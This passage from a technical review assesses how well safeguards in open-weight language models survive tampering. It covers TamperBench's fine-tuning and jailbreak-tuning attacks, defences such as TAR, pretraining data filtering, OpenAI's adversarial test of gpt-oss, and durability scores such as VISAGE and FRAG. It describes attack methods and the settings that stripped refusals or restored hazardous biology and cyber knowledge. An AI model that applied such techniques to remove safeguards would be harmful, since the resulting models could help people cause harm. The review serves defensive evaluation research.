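Some of the other rises in harmfulness would not have helped an attacker much either. Harmfulness for CTRAP on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest rate, but the model lost 13% of its capability score. For VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Both final models would exceed a limit like the 10% loss of accuracy that *TamperBench* allows, although an attacker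 could stop at an earlier checkpoint.

Each run used a single random seed. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs, but it could have affected the favourable result for VAA on Zephyr, which comes from three runs with different learning rates. The study used only one attack dataset, and the 600 capability questions had also been used in choosing the versions of four defences. SAM-unlearning was originally a method for removing biology knowledge, so its results apply to a version adapted for refusals. The six defences don't include any that work mainly by scrambling harmful information, as RepNoise does.

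### Searching for the most damaging attack

Hossain and colleagues varied the type of attack. *TamperBench* includes nine attacks, eight of which use fine-tuning. Two of these imitate accidental damage by training on harmless text from books, one with full-parameter training and the other with LoRA. Two more train on harmful examples, again with full-parameter training and LoRA respectively, and a fifth trains on harmful examples translated into French. The other three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed framing to the harmful examples. The ninth attack alters the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

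For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It could pick:

- a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, either constant or falling along a cosine curve
- a length between 16 and 1,024 steps
- one of three prompt formats
- a LoRA rank between 8 and 64, where the attack used LoRA

From the 40 trials, the researchers kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost accuracy. They did not vary warm-up in the search, even though a longer warm-up had been enough to break TAR. Low learning rates may make up for this, since they also worked against TAR.

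The main comparison covered 21 models. Sixteen were ordinary releases with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters: six from the Llama 3 family, eight from Qwen3 and two from Mistral. Half of these were base models and half had been trained further as assistants. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had released with defences, including TAR.

On every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the accuracy limit. A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full-parameter training and 0.81 with LoRA. An evaluator who could run only one kind of attack would therefore have lost little, on average, by choosing LoRA.

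In these results, undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 after malicious attacks, which leaves little variation for a fragility score to predict. An evaluator would need a weaker attack, or a record of how many steps each model withstood, to find differences in durability.

Smaller models had somewhat lower harmfulness scores because they were less capable, not because their safeguards lasted longer. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%, but the small model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. Ranking the models by harmfulness alone would therefore overstate the durability of the smaller model's safeguards.

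Among the five defended releases, TAR did best. It reduced the worst-case score by 0.12 relative to undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and still refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, while the undefended model refused 10%. But before any attack, TAR's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. When a language model graded the answers by their content, TAR's accuracy rose to 24%.

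The choice of judge also shifted the results. The figures above come from GPT-4o-mini following a written rubric. When a smaller model trained for grading was used instead, the undefended Llama's average after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Zloczower and colleagues used this kind of smaller judge and different test requests, so their scores aren't directly comparable with most of those in *TamperBench*.

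### Rebuilding defences and weakening the attack

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The seven were TAR, Booster, SDD, T-Vaccine (a version of Vaccine that trains only selected layers), CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune. They then repeated the attack searches on the 21 resulting models.

No defence resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. With Booster, SDD, CRL or RSN-Tune, harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

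These results are fairer to some methods than to others. The researchers mostly used the default settings from each original paper, and they could not find a benefit from RSN-Tune even with its developers' code. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's training data reduced the Llama model's accuracy just as much as CTRL did, so the part of CTRL that differs from ordinary fine-tuning may not have caused the loss.

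To see whether better settings would help, the team tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning reduced Booster's harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences. A developer who tested only the weak attack could have reported Booster on Qwen3-8B as a success.

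The team ran smaller, 30-trial searches on two larger models. Harmful LoRA training brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, somewhat above the figures for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that safeguards are more durable in larger models.

### One number for a whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that measuring a model only before and after an attack hides when its safeguard failed. They test it every 100 steps and combine the results into a tamper resistance integral:

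$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

$T$ is the length of the attack. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. A high TRI is meant to indicate a robust model. The paper's formula omits the division by $T$, but the published scores are all below 1, which implies that they are averages over the run. Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

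Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four full-parameter attacks of 500 steps on each of eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, came first with a score of 0.358. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains against disturbed activations, while an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. TAR came last, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

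TRI is a seriously flawed measure of durability. A model that guesses on every four-option question would score 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, giving it a TRI of about 0.19. That is higher than TAR's score and close to the 0.194 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A capable model that never had a biology safeguard can also do well just by knowing a lot about other subjects and only a moderate amount about hazardous ones. Phi-3-Mini's first place may therefore have little to do with resistance to fine-tuning.

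Averaging over time also removes the timing information that the checkpoints were supposed to provide. Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6. The first has a safety of 0.75 for 250 steps and then drops to 0.35, while the second has no safeguard to lose and stays at 0.55. Both get a TRI of 0.33.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. The most likely explanation is that it often failed to give a valid answer, which the scoring then counted as safe. Hossain and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on MMLU-Pro, where TAR failed to give an answer letter on 22% of the questions.

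Small differences in the ranking mean little. Each test used 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved one model's TRI from 0.314 to 0.292, more than the gap between the latent adversarial training model and ordinary Llama-3.1. The separate safety and capability curves are more useful than the integral because they can show when a safeguard failed and whether the model still worked.

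### Models trained on filtered data

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary, about 8% of the main training documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training.

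The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 52.8% to 39.9%. Much of the remaining accuracy came from clues in the wording of the answers. Removing the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone left 868 questions. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered model scored 34.7%.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Each attack went through the papers twice, taking 10,000 steps and covering 305 million tokens at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. They ran two attacks with full-parameter training and two with LoRA on each model. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biosecurity scores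 unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles activations on harmful text.

The attacks were much longer than usual. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with the attacks in ten earlier papers on recovering hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. In four of those papers, the attacks ran for 20 steps or fewer, and the longest attack in any of the ten ran for 3,000.

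O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the number of training steps probably wouldn't limit a real attacker. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and training texts cost over $200,000 to make. An attack budget for this kind of safeguard should therefore include the amount of relevant text the attacker has, as well as the length of training.

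The result also has a narrow scope. The unfiltered model was trained on little text by current standards and scored far below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got 64.6% on the same 868 biology questions. Filtering therefore withheld a modest amount of knowledge, and it might work differently for a stronger model. Filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt contained it, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. In a separate experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing toxic and harmful text from the training data made refusals only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

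In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a warm-up made the attacks slightly more successful. Rosati and colleagues later rescaled these models' weights without altering any of their answers, and this changed how well the same attack worked.

An attack of fixed length shows only whether the safeguard held for that long. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses hazardous knowledge at intervals during pretraining, measures how much compute an adversary needs to undo the safeguard. The adversary fine-tunes the protected model until its error on the hazardous subject is as low as that of a model trained normally on unfiltered data. This gives the attack a clear endpoint, but the compute needed still depends on how well the adversary trains.

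### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Model developers can run such attacks themselves before they release a model's weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

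They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and after mild tuning of the settings the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used specialist datasets and let the model browse the web, and for cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

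This test had a different purpose from the others. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could remove the refusals, and wanted to know how dangerous the model would then be. They compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the attacked model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival with web browsing.

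According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model did not reach the High level in either field. Because the refusals had failed, the case for release depended on the model's limited capabilities. That argument would not apply to a more capable model with equally fragile refusals.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the comparison is cautious. OpenAI had roughly halved several datasets to reduce the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues also checked the effect of this. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. Halving some sources evidently did not have the effect of the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

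METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. It considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them.

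OpenAI considered only recommendations from the review that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it had the right to approve METR's text before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The threat model also left out some possibilities, such as a biology company retraining the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishing the weights for others to build on.

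### What the tests cost

The published figures allow only a rough comparison of costs, because most papers report runs and steps but not computing time.

| Test | Runs | Steps per run | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six defences and eight undefended models | 96 | 3,375 | Not reported |
| Search over nine attacks on 21 models | About 6,700 | 16 to 1,024 when fine-tuning | Not reported |
| Tamper resistance integral for 11 models | 44 | 500 | Not reported |
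| Filtered-data models, per model | 4 | 10,000 | About 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors |
| OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; assumed attacker budget of at least $1 million |

The search included fewer than the 7,560 runs that 40 trials of all nine attacks would require, because Hossain and colleagues used fixed settings for the attack on internal representations. Each run of that attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. If the search had sampled every permitted run length equally often, the 6,720 fine-tuning trials would have averaged 333 steps each, or about 2.2 million steps in total.

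Evaluation adds to the work of training. Zloczower and colleagues ran 324,000 training steps and evaluated 2,016 checkpoints by generating and grading about two million answers to harmful requests. Testing only at the end of each run would have required 96,000 answers, but would have missed the cases in which harmfulness rose and then fell.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took 15,632 GPU-hours, while a single attack took about 34, or 0.2% as much. But a search of 320 trials, each 10,000 steps long, could take up to 11,000 GPU-hours, around 70% of the compute used to train the model.

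A developer who can afford the training can therefore normally afford a serious attack test of the model's final release. The cost is harder to justify when comparing dozens of intermediate versions or several settings of a defence, and a cheap fragility score would save the most in those cases.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A handful of failed runs proves little even about the attack that was tried. Suppose each run has the same probability $p$ of success and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. With five random seeds and no successes, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level satisfies

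$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

An attack that works 45% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Five failures therefore can't rule out such an attack, because there is still a 5% chance that it would fail all five times.

More repetitions narrow the range slowly. After one failed run, the upper limit on the success rate is 95%. The limit falls below 10% after 29 failures and below 1% after 299. After $n$ failures, the limit is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs.

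The same calculation doesn't apply to a search with 40 trials, because the trials are not repetitions of one attack. The risk is that the search misses the settings that work. If 5% of the permitted combinations would break the safeguard, 40 random trials would miss all of them 13% of the time. A guided search should do better when partial successes lead it towards stronger settings. But it may have few partial successes to learn from if most attempts wreck the model, as many attacks on TAR did.

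Every test also limits how much effort the attacker can use. Zloczower and colleagues apply the usual check for attacks on image classifiers to fine-tuning attacks. They plot success against effort and see whether doubling the effort still helps. A flat curve is better evidence than a single final result, but it isn't proof, because success can start rising again after a long plateau. They acknowledge that VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

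Running known attacks more times does not test a safeguard against the kinds of attack left out. *TamperBench* concentrates on refusals and omits safeguards based on missing knowledge, and its fine-tuning searches all use one optimiser. A side experiment with two other optimisers produced no stronger attacks, while increasing the harmful data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.70. Durability against fine-tuning also does not guarantee durability against other threats. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning fail against tampering that needs no training.

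## Scores computed from a model's weights

Researchers have checked three scores computed from a model's weights against real fine-tuning. VISAGE measures how well refusals survive random changes to the weights. Weight distance measures how far unlearning moved a model from its original weights, and FRAG measures which weights the unlearning changed. For all three, a high value should mean a robust model.

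### VISAGE and random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that four open chat models kept refusing harmful requests after small random changes to all their weights. Once the changes passed a certain size, refusals collapsed abruptly, often while the model still wrote fluent text. The paper uses the term "safety basin" for the region around the original weights where the model keeps refusing.

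To compute VISAGE, they pick a random direction $d$ in the space of all the weights and scale it so that in each layer it is as large as the layer's own weights. They then build altered models $\theta + \alpha d$ for about 20 values of $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5, put 80 harmful requests to each, and record the harmful-compliance rate $S(\alpha)$ as a percentage. The score is the average safety margin:

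$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100 - S(\alpha)\ \big|\ S(\alpha) < 100\,\big]$$

They average the result over three random directions, which makes about 60 altered models and 4,800 answers.

As written, the formula leaves out altered models that comply with everything. A model whose refusals collapse after a tiny change can therefore score as high as one whose refusals survive a large change, as long as each refuses reliably until its refusals collapse. Peng and colleagues describe the score as the average depth of the basin and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. Width seems more relevant to durability. They also identify refusals by searching for keywords, so gibberish from a badly altered model counts as compliance.

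The test against fine-tuning covered two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which share a base model. Each model went through five passes of full-parameter training on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and its compliance was measured on 520 requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
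| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score held up slightly better. But a score with no predictive value would rank two models correctly half the time, and the compliance rates before training gave the same ranking. The gap between the models after training was never more than four points, and training on ten examples removed most refusals from both.

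The scores also depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Vicuna scores 81.6 with Llama-2's system prompt, while Llama-2 scores 80.7 with no system prompt, which reverses their order. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 falls from 74.1 to 20.8 without its system prompt. Anyone who has downloaded a model can choose any prompt, so a developer would at least have to report the lowest score. Even with the default prompt, the paper gives Vicuna 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another.

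### Why random directions may miss an attack

In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. For seven billion weights this is roughly 0.00001, so the two directions are almost at right angles. Peng and colleagues therefore plotted the course of their fine-tuning runs along the line from the starting weights to the final ones, because a random direction would have missed nearly all the movement.

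Averaging over random directions also dilutes the few that matter. Let $L$ be the model's error on the refusals it should give, and let $u$ be a random direction of length 1. For a small step of size $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + r u)\big] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{r^2}{2n}\,\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature in all $n$ directions. If only one direction in seven billion led to compliance, its contribution to the average would be divided by seven billion, whereas an attacker's gradient would point along it. The approximation fails for changes as large as those in VISAGE, so it gives a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the score is useless.

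Experiments on unlearning show how much the direction of a weight change can matter. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise that moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a distance of 404. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, moved the weights a distance of 26 and lowered accuracy to 47.9%.

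Later attack results give VISAGE little support. The score ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct first among the four models, but in the searches by Hossain and colleagues, malicious attacks made that model as harmful as any undefended model of its size. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, whereas Hossain and colleagues found no sign that larger models had more durable safeguards. Their attacks broke every model, however, so they could have hidden differences in how quickly the refusals failed.

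### Distance from the original weights

If unlearning barely moves a model's weights, a little more training might easily move them back. A simple score based on this idea is the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

It takes one pass through two files and requires no prompts.

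Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this score in small image classifiers. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, so they could retrain it from scratch without the images it was supposed to forget. The retrained model shows what complete forgetting looks like, a comparison that is rarely practical for a large language model.

In their main experiment, the model had to forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier can label a typical aeroplane correctly without having seen that picture. After unlearning, they trained the model for ten more passes on the images it was allowed to keep, sometimes adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. Several unlearning methods had brought accuracy on the forgotten pictures down to around 50%. Further training on the permitted images alone brought it back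 to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%, so the unlearned models' weights must still have contained the forgotten information.

Siddiqui and colleagues then compared how far each of twelve methods had moved the weights. Judging from plots, they found that methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted relearning better. They tested this link by building methods that deliberately increase the distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the permitted images. With 11 million weights and noise of standard deviation 0.02, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg trains the model to move away from its original weights while still classifying the permitted images correctly. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods.

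The table below gives their results on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. The attack used no forgotten images.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten images before attack | After attack | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB (an earlier method) | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

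SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg appeared almost equally poor at forgetting before the attack, but ended nearly 20 points apart. A standard privacy test, used to detect whether a model was trained on a given image, would not have separated the weak methods from the strong ones either. It scored close to chance for nearly every method on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used in the main experiment.

### What distance leaves out

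The link between distance and durability could partly reflect the length of training. One of the methods continues training on the permitted images while shrinking the weights. After one pass, an attack brought accuracy on the forgotten images back to 99.99%, and after 100 passes, to 66%. More training moves the weights farther, but it also allows more time to overwrite what the model had learned. Weight Distortion is better evidence for distance, because a single pass of repair after adding the noise held accuracy to 61% after the attack.

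Damage is another possible explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods with the best resistance had the lowest test accuracy. The results also depended on the settings. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning when they moved it to ResNet-34, a model with almost twice as many weights, and kept the same settings. They suspect the settings were wrong for the larger model.

An attacker doesn't need to restore the original weights. Many different sets of weights can contain the same knowledge, and one of them may be close to the unlearned model even if the original is far away. Some large changes to the weights don't alter any of the model's answers, so distance from the original weights alone can't establish that the unlearned model has lost any knowledge.

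### Barriers between models

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked at what lies between the original and unlearned weights. They mixed the two models in different proportions,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and measured the accuracy of each mixture. If the mixtures work about as well as the two end points, the models are linearly mode-connected. If the error rises in between, there is a barrier, whose height is the largest error along the line minus the error at the worse end. A high barrier should indicate a robust model, since further training would have to go over or around it to return to the original.

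There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, and between the original and the models produced by two methods with some resistance to relearning. SCRUB's model had no barrier. When the researchers trained a model to create a barrier, its barrier was higher than those from the other methods, but it resisted relearning on CIFAR-10 less well than the two methods that increase distance. Its weights had moved only a short way from the original. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the barrier method resisted relearning well. Overall, the researchers judged distance the more reliable score.

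In language models, the barrier has so far been nearly useless for ranking. Chen and colleagues measured it for 46 unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. It was exactly zero for 42, including versions that differed greatly in how much they relearned. The other four all came from a method that deletes whole neurons.

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) followed a smooth path between two versions of a language model that had unlearned news articles with RMU. Accuracy on the forgotten and retained material stayed about the same along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage swung between roughly −100 and +100. This is another reason for caution, because it shows that models joined by a smooth path can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss, although privacy leakage is different from durability.

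They also interpolated linearly between the weights of original and unlearned language models, as Siddiqui and colleagues had done with classifiers. Moving toward the unlearned model, the interpolated models behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, then stopped reciting the forgotten text, and only later lost the underlying knowledge. The same distance can therefore correspond to very different amounts of forgetting, depending on where along the line it falls.

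### How FRAG works

Chen and colleagues argue that durability depends on which weights unlearning changes. Their score, FRAG (forget–retain alignment gap), is high when unlearning mainly changes weights that matter for the material to be forgotten and leaves alone those that matter for everything else.

The calculation starts by running the original model on a sample of text to forget and a sample of text to retain. For each input $j$ to a layer, it records the typical size of the activation on the two samples, $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$. Each weight $W_{ij}$ then gets two importance values:

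$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change in every weight, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional and 0 when they have no overlap.

Take a layer with three weights, each equal to 1. Suppose their inputs have activations of 4, 2 and 1 on the text to forget, and 1, 2 and 4 on the text to retain. Then $F = (4, 1, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 1, 4)$. Four possible edits give these results:

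| Edit | Distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first weight to zero | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Set the third weight to zero | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.97 | −0.91 |
| Reduce all three by 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Reduce the first weight by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

The first three edits are equally large, so they have the same distance but different FRAG scores. The last row shows a weakness of FRAG, which is that it ignores the size of the change. Reducing a weight by a tenth scores as well as deleting it, even though the model may have unlearned nothing, so an evaluator has to check separately that the unlearning worked.

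The argument for FRAG comes from how training updates a weight. In a simple layer, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error signal at the layer's output. If the input $x_j$ is close to zero on the attacker's training data, the weight hardly moves. An edit to weights that respond only to the forgotten material should therefore survive fine-tuning on other text. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens once the attacker also has some of the forgotten material, because that text activates the edited weights again.

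FRAG uses 128 short text samples of each kind. On one graphics card, it takes 25 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model and about four minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model. The shortest relearning attack in the paper takes about 30 minutes for the smaller model and more than an hour for the larger one. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead measure durability by having the model relearn the material and adding up the remaining error at each step, which requires a short attack on every model.

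### A pruning method built on the same idea

Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into an unlearning method called FRP (forget–retain pruning). It scores each weight by its importance for the text to be forgotten, minus a small penalty for its importance for the text to be retained, plus a bonus if the weight is large. It then ranks the weights in each row of a layer by this score and sets the top 3% to zero.

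The main tests used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. A value of 0.7 means the model needs to see the first 30%. The strongest attack trained the model for one pass over the forgotten and retained data together.

When the one-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 10% of the data, this attack raised extraction strength by 0.644 after RMU but by only 0.059 after FRP. The model pruned with FRP was less useful, scoring 0.408 for general performance compared with 0.577 for RMU. But even among versions of similar usefulness, RMU models relearned between 1.9 and 4.9 times as much as FRP models.

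FRP slows relearning but does not prevent it. After ten passes instead of one, extraction strength reached 0.752 for FRP and 0.999 for RMU. A model that had never been trained on the authors reached 0.365 under the same attack, so new learning accounts for less than half of the FRP figure. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FRP reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, well above chance. After an attack with retained data, accuracy was 41.7%, so the edit held, but much of the material remained in the model.

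### The reported correlations

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 unlearned models. They used five methods to make Llama models with one and three billion parameters forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the TOFU data. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forgotten data while keeping it low on the rest, and NPO is a gentler variant that treats the forgotten answers as dispreferred. These two methods and RMU are dense, meaning they make small changes to nearly all the weights they train. FRP and SP (selective pruning) are sparse methods, which make large changes to a small share of the weights.

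The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each score with the rise in extraction strength after the strongest attack. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. For a good durability score it should be strongly negative, because models with higher scores should relearn less. It was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the six FRP models, which the researchers had designed to do well on FRAG, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10.

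The 30 models included none that unlearning had ruined. The researchers tested such models separately by pruning the small Llama model with three crude rules that reduced its usefulness to zero. The damaged versions were about twice as far from the original as the FRP version, so judged by distance, they would seem more robust. Their FRAG scores were close to zero, compared with 2.1 for FRP (the published scores are multiplied by 100). Placement clearly affects FRAG, and pruning alone does not guarantee a high score. But an ordinary test of usefulness would also have rejected the ruined models.

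FRAG gave mixed results in the noise experiment on Qwen. FRP scored 9.2 and the two noisy versions scored 0.39, as the researchers had hoped. But RMU scored only 0.19, even though it had removed some of the cybersecurity knowledge and the noise had removed almost none. On Zephyr-7B, a version that NPO had reduced to guessing scored 0.18, and the RMU version, which kept nearly all its general knowledge, scored 0.11.

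### Do the FRAG correlations hold up?

Averages over the three forget-set sizes and three kinds of attack already suggest a problem. They include gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the forgotten data, even though it ruined some models.

| Method | Type | FRAG, 1B model | Rise in extraction strength, 1B | FRAG, 3B model | Rise in extraction strength, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Dense | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.002 | 0.106 |
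| Gradient ascent | Dense | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| GradDiff | Dense | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.005 | 0.267 |
| RMU | Dense | 0.004 | 0.420 | 0.007 | 0.284 |
| SP | Sparse | 0.393 | 0.079 | 0.941 | 0.204 |

On the smaller model, FRAG ranks the four dense methods in exactly the wrong order, since higher scores go with more relearning. The larger model shows the same pattern apart from a tie. The differences in FRAG are tiny, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates sparse from dense methods much better than it ranks the dense ones.

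Recalculating the correlations from the individual model scores in the paper's appendix reproduces the published values for distance (−0.36 and −0.10) but not for FRAG. The last column below replaces FRAG with a label that records only whether the method is sparse.

| Models | FRAG, as reported | FRAG, recalculated | Sparse or dense label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.64 |
| 24 without FRP | −0.74 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
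| 18 dense models | Not reported | +0.09 | Not applicable |

Rounding can't explain the gap. The appendix gives FRAG to three decimal places, which leaves several models tied, but breaking every tie in FRAG's favour only brings the correlation for 24 models to −0.38. Since the distance figures match, the calculation appears to use the right models. Either the published scores or correlations contain a mistake, or the two come from different runs.

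The recalculated figures depend mostly on the gap between sparse and dense methods. Whether a method is sparse is, on its own, a slightly better predictor of relearning than FRAG, and among the dense models FRAG has essentially no predictive value. A developer already knows which kind of method produced a model without computing a score.

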